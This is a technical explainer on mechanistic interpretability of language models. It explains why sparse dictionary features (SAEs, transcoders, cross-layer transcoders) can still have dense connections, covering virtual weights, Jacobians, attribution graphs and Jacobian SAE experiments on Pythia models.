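# Why sparse features can still have dense connections

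## Features, connections and what counts as sparse

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that aims to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs, by finding the parts of the computation and tracing how they affect one another. Much of this work on language models uses sparse dictionaries, which are large sets of learned units, or features, that stand in for the network's own activity. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name. But an explanation also needs the connections between features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) graphed these connections for language models at the AI company Anthropic. On the order of a hundred features were active at each token (a word or piece of a word), yet the graph for even a short prompt could have millions of edges.

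Having few active features does not imply having few connections between them. The number of connections depends on how one defines a connection and how small it must be before one treats it as absent.

### Dictionaries of features

Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector of numbers for each token and update it layer by layer. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) work on one token at a time. An MLP takes dot products of the stream with its input weights, passes each result through a nonlinear function (each such unit is a neuron), and adds a weighted sum of the outcomes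 back into the stream. Researchers say a layer "reads from" and "writes to" the stream, meaning the linear operations at the layer's input and output. Because all layers share one stream, anything an early layer writes is available to every later one.

The residual stream has a few hundred dimensions in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one, and models seem to represent far more properties of text than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that they could store more features than they had dimensions, which is called superposition. This is possible because a space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with n. Since the directions overlap slightly, a feature that is present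 also produces small values along the directions of other features, which is called interference. Interference stays low if features are rare, because few of them are present together and a nonlinear function can filter out small values. It was unclear in 2022 how far the toy result carries over to full-size models, but dictionary methods assume that something like it holds.

A dictionary is an attempt to unpack these directions again. It has an encoder and a decoder:

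$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is a vector from the model, and $a$ is a list with one number for each feature, the feature's activation. The list is usually many times longer than $x$. Each feature has a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, its encoder vector, whose dot product with $x$ (plus a bias) determines how strongly the feature activates. It also has a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder vector, which is multiplied by the activation and added to the output. The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to exactly zero. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. JumpReLU sets everything below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero.

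The types of dictionary differ in what $\hat{y}$ has to match:

- In a sparse autoencoder (SAE) the target is $x$ itself. The features describe the model's activity at one point and say nothing directly about how the model computed it.
- In a transcoder, $x$ is the input of an MLP and the target is that MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders as replacements for MLPs, so that a few active features do the work of a layer full of active neurons.
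- A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has features that read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and of all later ones, with a separate decoder for each.

For a CLT the decoder formula becomes a sum over layers. Leaving out biases, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) write this sum over strictly earlier layers, while Ameisen and colleagues include the feature's own layer, as here. CLTs have the extra decoders because similar features tend to appear in the transcoders of successive layers, and a CLT can merge these copies into a single feature.

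Training minimises the squared distance between $\hat{y}$ and its target. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the objective usually has a second term that penalises activations to keep few features active. TopK needs no such term because it fixes the number of active features. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the number of features with nonzero activations on a token, averaged over a large body of text. A dictionary with thousands or millions of features and an L0 of a hundred is sparse in this sense. Neither L0 nor the standard training objective contains any term for the connections between features.

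### Weights, slopes and attributions

The simplest kind of connection is a fixed one. Suppose that feature $s$ writes to the residual stream with decoder vector $d_s$ and a later feature $t$ reads from it with encoder vector $e_t$. The virtual weight from $s$ to $t$ is their inner product:

$$V_{s \to t} = d_s \cdot e_t$$

For a CLT, $d_s$ is the sum of the feature's decoder vectors for every layer from its own through the last one before $t$ reads. The formula doesn't include the input, so a virtual weight is the same for every prompt and exists even for pairs of features that are never active together. Some virtual weights arise only because many features share a limited space, and these are called interference weights.

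A virtual weight leaves out whatever the model's own MLPs do between the two features. To include it, one can ask how much the activation of $t$ changes when the activation of $s$ changes slightly on a particular input:

$$J_{ts} = \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

The table of all these slopes is the Jacobian. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compute it for a pair of SAEs, one on an MLP's input and one on its output. They decode the first SAE's active features into a vector, run the MLP on it, encode the result with the second SAE, and take the slopes of the whole chain.

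These slopes vary from one input to the next, because a ReLU neuron passes changes along only when it is on, and which neurons are on depends on everything else in the stream. Dunefsky and colleagues raise this as an objection to tracing circuits through MLPs with SAEs. Researchers might find that, on one input, a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP is important for activating some feature after it. This would not show whether a feature for English surnames does the same on other inputs, or whether the Polish one sometimes fires with no effect.

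Neither a weight nor a slope gives the amount that a feature actually supplied. That amount is the attribution, the source's activation times the weight between the two features:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

When both features are on the same token and connected only through the residual stream, $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight. Dunefsky and colleagues stress that the attribution then splits into an activation that depends on the input and a weight that does not.

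Features at different tokens can only affect one another through attention, so Ameisen and colleagues include paths through attention in $w_{s \to t}$. They freeze the attention patterns and the model's rescaling of the stream at their values on the prompt, and they block changes from passing through the original MLPs, which the CLT features replace. This makes everything between two features linear, so the attributions into a feature add up exactly, apart from any bias, to its preactivation, the input to $\sigma$. These attributions are the edges of the prompt's attribution graph. For the sums to be exact, the graph must also have nodes for the token embeddings and error nodes for the part of the MLP outputs that the dictionary doesn't reproduce.

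A small invented example shows how much the three quantities can differ. The residual stream has two dimensions. Features P and Q write to it at an early layer with decoder vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1). Feature T reads from it later with encoder vector (1, 0.5), followed by a ReLU. A single MLP neuron acts in between. It takes the second coordinate of the stream, subtracts 1, applies a ReLU, and adds the result times (−0.5, 0) to the stream.

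On an input where P is inactive and Q has an activation of 3, the stream is (0, 3). The neuron outputs 2 and adds (−1, 0) to the stream, so T's activation is −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5.

| Connection | Source activation | Virtual weight | Slope | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P to T | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Q to T | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

P has by far the larger virtual weight but contributes nothing because it is inactive. Q contributes 1.5, but its slope is zero because raising Q by 0.1 adds 0.05 to T directly and subtracts 0.05 through the neuron. The neuron's contribution of −1 reaches T separately. In an attribution graph, it would come from the features that replace the neuron or from an error node.

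On another input, P is 1, Q is 0.5, and the neuron is off. T then activates at 2.25. Its slopes are 2 for P and 0.5 for Q, the same as the virtual weights, so the attributions are 2 and 0.25. A graph of T's connections based only on the first input would omit P, which is T's strongest source on the second.

The slope of 2 for P depends on the convention that we can nudge an inactive feature upwards. Farnik and colleagues instead set the slopes from inactive features to zero, because their SAEs use TopK and could never produce the more than $k$ active features that such a nudge would create. Under their rule, both slopes on the first input would be zero.

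### Dense relative to a threshold

$\sigma$ sets many activations to exactly zero. Nothing in an ordinary dictionary does the same for connections, so two active features will nearly always have some slope or attribution between them, however tiny. Farnik and colleagues make this point about the Jacobian, and therefore report the share of slopes whose absolute value exceeds a chosen level, such as 0.01, instead of counting exact zeros. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly computes the full attribution graph, then drops every edge whose attribution is smaller in absolute value than a cutoff. In this usage, a set of connections is dense when few of them are close to zero, so a claim of density means little without a stated cutoff.

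Density also depends on which pairs of features one counts. Two SAEs with 32,000 features each and TopK with $k = 32$ have 32,000 × 32,000 pairs, about a billion, but only 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them join two active features on any one token. Even if all 1,024 slopes were large, only one entry in a million would be nonzero, so the Jacobian would count as extremely sparse if one included all pairs. Farnik and colleagues instead measure density among the 1,024 active pairs. This is more useful for explaining what happened on the token, since the other entries are zero by construction. Virtual weights belong to the dictionary as a whole, so their density covers all pairs of features unless one brings in data on which features are active together.

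The effect of a cutoff also depends on how the dictionary's features are scaled. Doubling a feature's encoder vector, bias and any threshold while halving its decoder vector leaves the dictionary's output unchanged, but it doubles the feature's activation and halves its virtual weights to later features. A connection just above a cutoff of 0.01 would then fall below it, even though the computation is the same. Attributions from the feature stay the same because the two changes cancel, but attributions to it double. Shares of a feature's total input are unaffected, so they are easier to compare across dictionaries than raw sizes.

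The word "dense" is also used in this literature to describe single features. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a feature, or "latent", dense if it is active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Some dense latents, for example, track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, which is relevant almost everywhere in a text. This kind of density measures how often a feature is active across many inputs, not how many connections it has when it is active. A feature that fires on half of all tokens could have sizeable connections to only a handful of others, while a hundred features that each fire on one token in ten thousand could all be connected to one another on a token where they are all active.

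## Why few active features do not mean few connections

When one dictionary's features feed into another's and $k$ features of each are active on a token, there are at most $k^2$ connections on that token, but all $k^2$ pairs can be connected. Lowering $k$ from 32 to 16 cuts the number of pairs from 1,024 to 256, but gives no reason to expect a smaller share of them to exceed a given cutoff. Several causes can bring the actual number of connections close to the $k^2$ limit.

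### No term for connections in training

The loss that Ameisen and colleagues minimise when they train a CLT has two parts:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the penalty on activations, which are scaled here by the length of each feature's decoder vectors. The researchers choose the constants $\lambda$ and $c$. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts active features. Each term in the penalty involves only one feature, whereas a connection involves two.

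Suppose that 100 earlier features are active and that a later feature T needs a total input of 1 for the reconstruction to be accurate. One of the 100 could supply all of it, or each could supply 0.01. In both cases, the same features are active and T's activation is 1. If the reconstructions are also equally good, the loss is the same, so training does not favour one connection over a hundred.

This explains why small connections can survive training, but not where they come from. If each step of the model's computation used only a few features, a dictionary could end up with few connections even though its loss has no term penalizing them. Farnik and colleagues tested the effect of adding such a penalty to the connections between two SAEs.

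### Overlapping directions

Some small connections arise because many features are packed into a limited space. Treating the features' directions as random gives a simple estimate of how large these connections are. The figures below are illustrative arithmetic, not measurements of a model.

Two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions have an inner product that averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 1,000 dimensions, the typical size is about 0.03. Suppose that a feature writes along one such direction and 32,000 later features read along others:

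| Cutoff (absolute value) | Share of pairs above it | Later features above it, of 32,000 | Active pairs above it, of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 75% | about 24,000 | about 770 |
| 0.03 | 34% | about 11,000 | about 350 |
| 0.1 | 0.16% | about 50 | 1 or 2 |

Very few of these weights exceed 0.1, but small weights can matter together. If every active input has an activation of 1 and the signs of the overlaps are random, the contributions partly cancel and their sum has a typical size of

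$$\sqrt{k} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

This is about 0.18 for 32 active inputs and about 1.0 for 1,000, which is as much as a single feature contributes when its decoder vector points exactly along the later feature's encoder vector. A thousand inputs is realistic for a short prompt, since ten tokens with a hundred active features each would provide them. However, inputs from other tokens pass through attention, so their weights are different. None of the thousand would stand out in a list of T's inputs, but removing them all could change T's activation as much as removing its one strong input.

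Arranging the directions more cleverly would not remove the overlap. If the 32,000 encoder vectors are spread evenly over all 1,000 dimensions, the squares of any unit decoder vector's inner products with them must add up to 32,000/1,000 = 32. The arrangement affects only how this total is divided. It could come from 32,000 overlaps of about 0.03, or from 128 overlaps of 0.5 with the rest zero. Some overlap is therefore unavoidable, but it produces a long tail of small weights only if it is spread thinly, as it is for random directions.

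Trained features are not arranged at random. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained autoencoders to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of text. Each word $i$ is a known feature $f_i$ with a direction $w_i$, and the network reconstructs it as

$$\hat{f}_i = \sigma\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle w_i, w_j \rangle f_j + b_i\Big)$$

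The first term is the word's own contribution, and the sum is the interference from other words. If the words were rare and unrelated, the interference would be noise for the ReLU to filter out, as in the earlier toy models. But words in real text are correlated, and Prieto and colleagues found that the networks could place related words so that their overlaps helped with reconstruction. "December", for example, contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas".

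In the limiting case, where the autoencoder is purely linear and its data fit entirely into its $m$ dimensions, the interference equals $(1 - \|w_i\|^2) f_i$, apart from biases, so it is proportional to the word's true value. The squared lengths then add up to $m$, so with 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, a word's own term would on average supply 2 per cent of its reconstruction, and the other 98 per cent would come from its overlaps with other words. Real text fits only approximately into so few dimensions, and the networks with a ReLU moved towards this solution mainly when they had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights.

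If a language model's features behave similarly, the random estimate is too low for features that are often active together. Thirty-two overlaps of random size but the same sign add up to about 0.8, compared with 0.18 when the signs are random. Overlap also depends on the number of dimensions available. When Prieto and colleagues compressed 12 features with a circular pattern of correlations into fewer than six dimensions, the network with a ReLU arranged them in a circle, so each feature overlapped with most of the others. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with 12, the overlap disappeared.

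Correlations can also cause large overlaps between features that are never active together. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a small network on two sets of 100 features each, with only one set active on any input. The weights between the two sets varied more than the weights within a set, and some were very large and negative. These weights never contribute to an attribution, because the two sets are never active together. In such a case, the connections between active features are smaller than you would expect from the full set of virtual weights.

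There is also evidence that some dictionaries stay close to random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 160 whose loss levelled off early in training, while its decoder vectors were still near their random starting directions. The overlaps between its features could still be far from random. Suppose every decoder vector keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction, the minimum imposed in a related experiment in the paper. The remaining component of each vector has length 0.6, and if these components point in the same direction for two features, the features overlap by about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, more than ten times the typical random value.

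### Many specific features instead of a general one

Larger dictionaries tend to divide general features into specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a dictionary might have features for "elephant", "lizard" and "cat" but none for "animal". A later feature that responds to animals then has a separate connection from each of them. With a thousand animal features, it has a thousand connections, although the model may be using only one property, that of being an animal.

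Feature splitting has a larger effect on the table of virtual weights than on the graph for one prompt. A sentence about an elephant activates the elephant feature and perhaps a few related ones, so its graph shows only the connections from those features. The graph for a sentence about a lizard shows different connections to the same later feature, so someone comparing the two graphs could miss that they show the same mechanism.

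Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, completes with the word "during", and looked for a general CLT feature that was active on all twelve. They found none. Each feature that promoted "during" was active on only some of the prompts, and features seemed to become less general as the CLT grew. Twelve hand-written prompts are a small sample, and each specific feature may represent a real difference in context. But the model's output does have a general direction for "during", because the word's score comes from the inner product of the residual stream with one fixed vector. All the specific features that promote the word have to connect to that same output.

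The penalty on active features can make the problem worse. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied cases where one feature implies another. For example, every "short" token also starts with S. An accurate dictionary would activate two features on "short", one for the word and one for the letter. But the SAE can reconstruct the same vector with one active feature if it adds the "starts with S" direction to the decoder vector for "short" and keeps the letter feature inactive on that word. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and prove that it lowers the loss in a simple hierarchical case.

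In an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google, researchers found a feature that otherwise tracked words starting with S but was inactive on "short". The feature for "short" had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the letter feature's. But its activation was about five times as high, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream. Removing the "short" feature greatly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers took out the feature's component along the "starts with S" direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

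A later feature that depends on the first letter therefore needs connections from the letter feature, the "short" feature, and every other word feature that has absorbed the letter. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in SAEs with more features and in those with a lower L0. They warn that describing a model's behaviour may take many more features than expected. In this case, making activity sparser can increase the number of connections across inputs.

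Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, that there may be no dictionary whose features are exactly as general as the ones the model uses, so looking for one may not solve the problem. He imagines a model that represents 1,000 animals as directions in a 50-dimensional space. Fifty directions for attributes such as size and furriness span the same space. Circuits that look up facts about elephants read the elephant direction, while circuits that work with the size of animals, houses or economies read the size direction.

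The model's activity in this space can be written in full as a sum over animals or as a sum over attributes. If the dictionary's features are the animals, circuits for animal facts have few connections, but a circuit that reads size has 1,000 small connections that matter together. If the features are the attributes, a circuit that reads "cat" has 50 connections. Including both sets at full strength would count everything twice. Including both at half strength would reconstruct the activity correctly, but the elephant circuit would get half its input from the elephant feature and half from the 50 attributes. As Bushnaq notes, the animal features are sparse, so on a single input the size circuit would have connections only from the few active animals.

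One commenter objected that the attributes are the real units, since the model can't represent an elephant apart from its attributes. Bushnaq agreed that it can't, but replied that some combinations of attributes have their own circuits, which would be very hard to recognise in a graph made only of attributes. Who is right depends on whether language models contain many circuits that read general and specific directions in the same space. Bushnaq thinks they probably do, but calls this a guess. The "during" test doesn't settle the question, because it shows which features the dictionary has rather than which directions the model's circuits read.

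### Features that are active on many tokens

A feature can contribute to another only when it is active, so frequently active features can do so more often. In a dictionary of 16,384 features with an L0 of 100, the average feature is active on 0.6 per cent of tokens. A feature active on half of all tokens can contribute about 80 times as often.

These dense latents do not seem to be accidents of training. Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, then zeroed the part of the model's activity that lay in the space spanned by the SAE's dense latents. A new SAE trained on the altered activity had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of other features, the new SAE still had dense latents.

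Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they sorted those into six classes. The first class tracks position in the text, and the second responds to nouns, verbs and other content words. Latents in the third each promote next tokens that start with a particular letter. The fourth class reconstructs the direction in which the activity varies most, and the fifth affects how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The sixth seems to follow the current topic of a passage, so a connection from one of these latents might mean one thing in a text about casinos and another in a text about healthcare.

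Sun and colleagues did not measure connections between features, so the idea that dense latents are hubs connected to a large part of the graph is an inference. Their other findings support it only in part. Most of the very frequent features come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder vectors, so the two features represent opposite directions along one line. Such a pair has two virtual weights to each later feature, with opposite signs, where a single signed variable would have one. On a given token, though, normally only one of the pair is active.

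The class of features that affects how evenly the model spreads its probability could have fewer visible connections than its activity suggests. Its effect became much weaker when Sun and colleagues held fixed the factor by which the model rescales the residual stream. Attribution graphs also hold this factor fixed, so their edges would leave out much of what these features do.

### Computations that combine many inputs

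The remaining possibility is that there are many connections because the model uses many inputs. This can happen in two ways, which affect the graph for a single prompt differently. In the first, a feature responds to any one of many alternatives. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found features that promote numbers ending in 5 and receive input from features for "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and other sums ending in 5. These features have many inputs, but each addition problem uses only a small share of them.

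Alternatively, many weak contributions may add up on the same input. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer transformer that correctly predicts the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE". The direct path from the current token, the path through attention and the path through the MLP each give their highest score to a different wrong token. "E" has the highest total score because all three paths score it fairly highly. An explanation that kept only the largest contribution from each path would predict the wrong ending.

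The note expands this model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. More than 2.9 million of these are helpful, meaning that removing one makes the model's predictions worse on average. The note suggests that a better set of features might need fewer, so the count depends partly on the dictionary and does not directly measure how many inputs the model uses.

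Ordinary training can also favour spreading a computation out. Many models are trained with weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights. A single feature with an activation of 1 needs a weight of 1 to supply an input of 1, and the square of that weight is 1. If 100 features with the same information each have an activation of 1, each needs a weight of only 0.01, and the squares add up to 0.01. This comparison treats each connection as a separate parameter, whereas virtual weights share parameters. But it is consistent with the finding by Prieto and colleagues that their networks made more use of helpful overlaps under weight decay.

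### Telling the causes apart

Counting small connections can't distinguish these causes, but experiments that change the dictionary, the model or the set of connections could. The expectations below follow from the arguments above and are not reported results.

| Cause | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|
| No term for connections in training | Adding a penalty removes many connections while reconstruction and L0 stay about the same |
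| Overlapping directions | Typical weights shrink in wider models, and removing the small ones does not make predictions worse |
| Feature splitting | Many inputs have related meanings and similar effects, and a smaller dictionary replaces them with one |
| Circuits that read both general and specific directions | Changing the level of detail simplifies some circuits and complicates others |
| Frequently active features | The same few sources account for a large share of the inputs to many different features |
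| Computation with many inputs | Removing the small connections together makes predictions worse, whichever dictionary one uses |

The penalty experiment needs to be checked against the original model. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a dictionary can reconstruct a model's activity accurately and still compute it by a different mechanism. A penalised dictionary with few connections might therefore be using a simpler mechanism than the model does. Changing individual features in the model and comparing the effects with those the dictionary predicts would help rule this out.

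Removing connections one at a time is also not enough. In the calculation with 1,000 inputs, each contributes about 0.03, so each one looks unimportant even if the total is 1. Removing them together shows whether the total changes T's activation, and the effect on the model's predictions shows whether the lost input was useful or noise.

Olah and colleagues found further evidence by training a toy model twice from different random starts. The interference weights in the two runs were unrelated, while the useful weights were clearly positive in both. Making the same comparison in a language model would require matching features between runs, which feature splitting makes difficult. Helpful overlaps, such as the one between "December" and "Christmas", would also make the result less clear. They arise because space is limited, but they follow correlations in the data and improve the output,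 so they could recur across runs, and removing them could make predictions worse.

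## Two autoencoders around one layer

One way to look for a small set of connections is to keep the dictionaries fixed and fit the connections afterwards. An early, informal experiment tried this on Pythia-70M, a small open language model for research. The experimenter started with SAEs for the activity before and after an MLP, fitted a linear map from the first set of feature activations to the second, and compared it with a small nonlinear network fitted to the same data. The linear map was almost as accurate as the network for 78 per cent of output features in one layer, and for 96 to 99 per cent in four others. But the cutoff for "almost" was arbitrary, and a feature that rarely fires has a small average error under either method, so these percentages may make the linear map look better than it is.

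The experimenter then penalised the size of the map's weights so that weak ones would shrink towards zero. Some of the remaining connections were easy to interpret. One output feature was roughly 0.26 times a feature for "former", plus 0.23 times one for "old", plus 0.10 times one for "young". Another was a feature for words like "said" minus one for "said" after a quotation, which left "said" with no quotation before it.

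A map like this predicts activations from other activations without running the MLP, so an input feature can get a large weight just because it tends to be active together with the real cause. The dictionaries also stay fixed, so the map can't show whether other features would have had fewer connections. Farnik and colleagues dealt with both problems by calculating the slopes through the MLP itself and training the features so that few of those slopes would be large.

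### Slopes through the MLP

With one SAE on each side of the MLP, the function from input features to output features is, leaving out biases,

$$F(a) = \text{TopK}\Big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{out}}\; W_2\,\varphi\big(W_1 W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{in}}\, \text{TopK}(a)\big)\Big)$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's input and output weights, and $\varphi$ is its nonlinear function. The inner TopK doesn't change the value of $F$, since $a$ already has only $k$ nonzero entries, but it sets the derivative of $F$ with respect to every inactive feature to zero.

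The chain rule gives the slope from an input feature $s$ to an output feature $t$. If either is inactive, one of the two TopK steps contributes a factor of zero. If both are active, each TopK contributes a factor of one, and the slope is a sum over the MLP's neurons:

$$J_{ts} = \sum_{n} \,(e_t \cdot w^{\text{out}}_n)\;\varphi'(z_n)\;(w^{\text{in}}_n \cdot d_s)$$

As before, $d_s$ is the source's decoder vector and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The input and output weights of neuron $n$ are $w^{\text{in}}_n$ and $w^{\text{out}}_n$. From right to left, the factors measure how strongly the source drives the neuron, how much the neuron's output changes with its input at $z_n$, and how strongly the neuron drives the target.

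The formula also shows why the slopes are rarely zero. An MLP in Pythia-410m has 4,096 neurons, which use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that usually passes on at least a little of any change in its input. Thousands of small terms would have to cancel for a slope to be zero.

All the slopes between active features fit into one product of three matrices:

$$J^{\text{active}} = \big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{active}}\, W_2\big)\;\text{diag}\big(\varphi'(z)\big)\;\big(W_1\, W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{active}}\big)$$

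The first matrix has $k$ rows and the last has $k$ columns, so the result is $k$ by $k$. For a training batch of 1,000 tokens and two dictionaries of 32,000 features, the full tables of slopes would hold about a trillion numbers. With $k = 32$, the active blocks hold about a million.

This makes it practical to calculate the Jacobian at every training step. On Pythia-70m, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes on average, only about a tenth longer than training two ordinary SAEs at 33 minutes each.

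### Penalising the slopes

The loss has a reconstruction term for each SAE and a new term for the connections:

$$L = \text{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{t,s}|J_{ts}|$$

MSE is the mean squared error, $x$ is the MLP's input and $y$ is its output. Dividing by $k^2$ turns the sum into the average size of the slopes between active features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this average in the loss. With $\lambda = 0$, the loss trains two ordinary SAEs independently.

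A made-up two-dimensional example shows what the penalty can change. Suppose that, for some set of inputs, the MLP turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 - x_2)$. If the input features point along the two axes and the output features read the two axes, all four slopes have an absolute value of 1. If the input features instead point along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, each affects only one output feature. Two slopes are then about 1.4 and the other two are zero, so the sum of the absolute values falls from 4 to about 2.8, although the MLP is the same.

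Singular value decomposition finds directions like these for any single linear map. Training doesn't always choose them because the features must also reconstruct the inputs. If most real inputs lie along one axis or the other, the original features need one active feature per input and the turned ones need two. With $k$ fixed, needing more active features reduces reconstruction accuracy. The map also changes between inputs as different neurons switch on, but the same features have to work for all inputs. The experiment therefore tests whether one set of features can describe the activity sparsely and also have few strong connections through the MLP.

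Shrinking the output SAE's encoder vectors is an easier way to make slopes smaller. Farnik and colleagues rescale every decoder vector to length 1 after each training step, so the decoder can't grow to compensate. Shrinking the encoder then makes the output activations too small and increases the reconstruction error, which discourages the shortcut but doesn't rule it out.

### What the penalty changed

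The main experiments used layer 15 of Pythia-410m, with $k = 32$ and 64 features for each dimension of the residual stream, or about 65,000 features per dictionary. Farnik and colleagues trained the SAEs on 300 million tokens. They then counted the slopes above several small cutoffs, using 10 million tokens that gave about 10 billion pairs of active features. The Jacobian SAEs had a far smaller share of slopes above the cutoffs than ordinary SAEs. The same was true in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m.

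Even with the penalty, slopes varied widely. For the median pair of features in Pythia-410m, the average absolute slope was about 0.0007, while one of the strongest pairs reached 0.4. The median was about 0.0045 in the layer studied in Pythia-160m and 0.0087 in the layer studied in Pythia-70m. A cutoff of 0.01 is therefore close to the typical slope in the smallest model and more than ten times the typical slope in the largest. The share of slopes above that cutoff is useful for comparing two dictionaries for the same layer, but it is a poor guide to which model has fewer connections.

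Counting slopes above a cutoff has another weakness, because a penalty on size may just make every slope smaller. If slopes follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 62 per cent of them are larger than 0.01 in absolute value. Shrinking every slope to a quarter of its size reduces that share to about 5 per cent, although the relative strengths of the connections stay the same.

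Farnik and colleagues checked for this by comparing norms, which summarise a whole table of slopes in one number:

$$\|J\|_p = \Big(\sum_{t,s} |J_{ts}|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The norm with $p = 1$ counts every slope in proportion to its size. As $p$ rises, the largest slopes count for more, until only the largest matters. If every slope shrinks by the same factor, so do all the norms. If the small slopes shrink and a few large ones stay large, the norms with low $p$ fall while those with high $p$ barely change. They found something closer to the second pattern, though the slopes also shrank somewhat overall. This answers the objection for the layer they checked, in Pythia-70m, where they averaged the norms over a million tokens.

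How much the penalty worsens reconstruction and predictions depends on $\lambda$. To measure the effect on predictions, Farnik and colleagues replaced the model's activity with an SAE's reconstruction and recorded how much worse the model predicted the next token, relative to setting the activity to zero. In Pythia-410m, a $\lambda$ of about 0.5 gave the best balance, with far sparser slopes than ordinary SAEs and only slightly worse predictions. The best value for Pythia-70m was about 1, and in the smaller models reconstruction and predictions got worse above that value.

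Almost all of the damage was in the output SAE, and Farnik and colleagues don't explain why. One reason may be that the formula for the slopes uses the input SAE's decoder vectors, which have a fixed length, but the output SAE's encoder vectors, which can shrink. Whatever the cause, the damage affects how to read the result, because the slopes describe only the part of the MLP's output that the output SAE captures. If the penalty makes that SAE miss more of the output, some connections may have disappeared from the table because their targets are no longer in the dictionary.

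The features of Jacobian SAEs seemed about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary SAEs. In an automated test, one language model wrote a description of a feature from examples, and another used the description to judge whether the feature was active on highlighted words. The two kinds of SAE got similar scores across the layers of Pythia-70m and the odd-numbered layers of Pythia-410m.

Interpreting the connections was harder. Farnik and colleagues show five of the 32 strongest pairs in Pythia-410m. In one, both features are active on the first part of negative contractions, such as "didn" in "didn't". In others, both respond to "non-", to pieces of German names, or to words about food service. These connections mostly carry a property from the MLP's input to its output. They don't show how the MLP builds a new feature out of several others.

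The remaining example is a little closer to that. Its input feature responds weakly to "there" and strongly to "may" or "would" after "there", while its output feature responds to both kinds of word. The researchers consider interpreting such pairs a subtle problem and leave it to later work. Their results show that an MLP's connections can be much sparser between well-chosen features, but don't yet show that a person can read the computation from those connections.

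### Do small slopes mean weak connections?

A slope describes only the effect of a very small change, so an input feature could have a slope of zero and still matter if removing it altogether would change the output. Farnik and colleagues tested this by varying one input feature over its normal range, holding the others fixed, and recording one output feature. In a sample of 10,000 of the resulting functions, 88 per cent were straight lines. Another 10 per cent looked like a JumpReLU, flat at zero up to some point and then a straight line, and 2 per cent were neither.

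They also tested a large change directly by subtracting 1 from the input feature's activation, which had a median of 2.5. In 97.7 per cent of 10 million pairs in Pythia-410m, the output feature changed by almost exactly the amount the slope predicted.

In the same test on Pythia-70m, the failures included about 2 per cent of pairs that had a slope near zero but a large change in the output feature. In most of these, the input feature's activation was just above the point where a JumpReLU-like function jumps, so subtracting 1 from it switched the output feature off. TopK makes such jumps likely because an output feature drops to zero when it is no longer among the $k$ largest.

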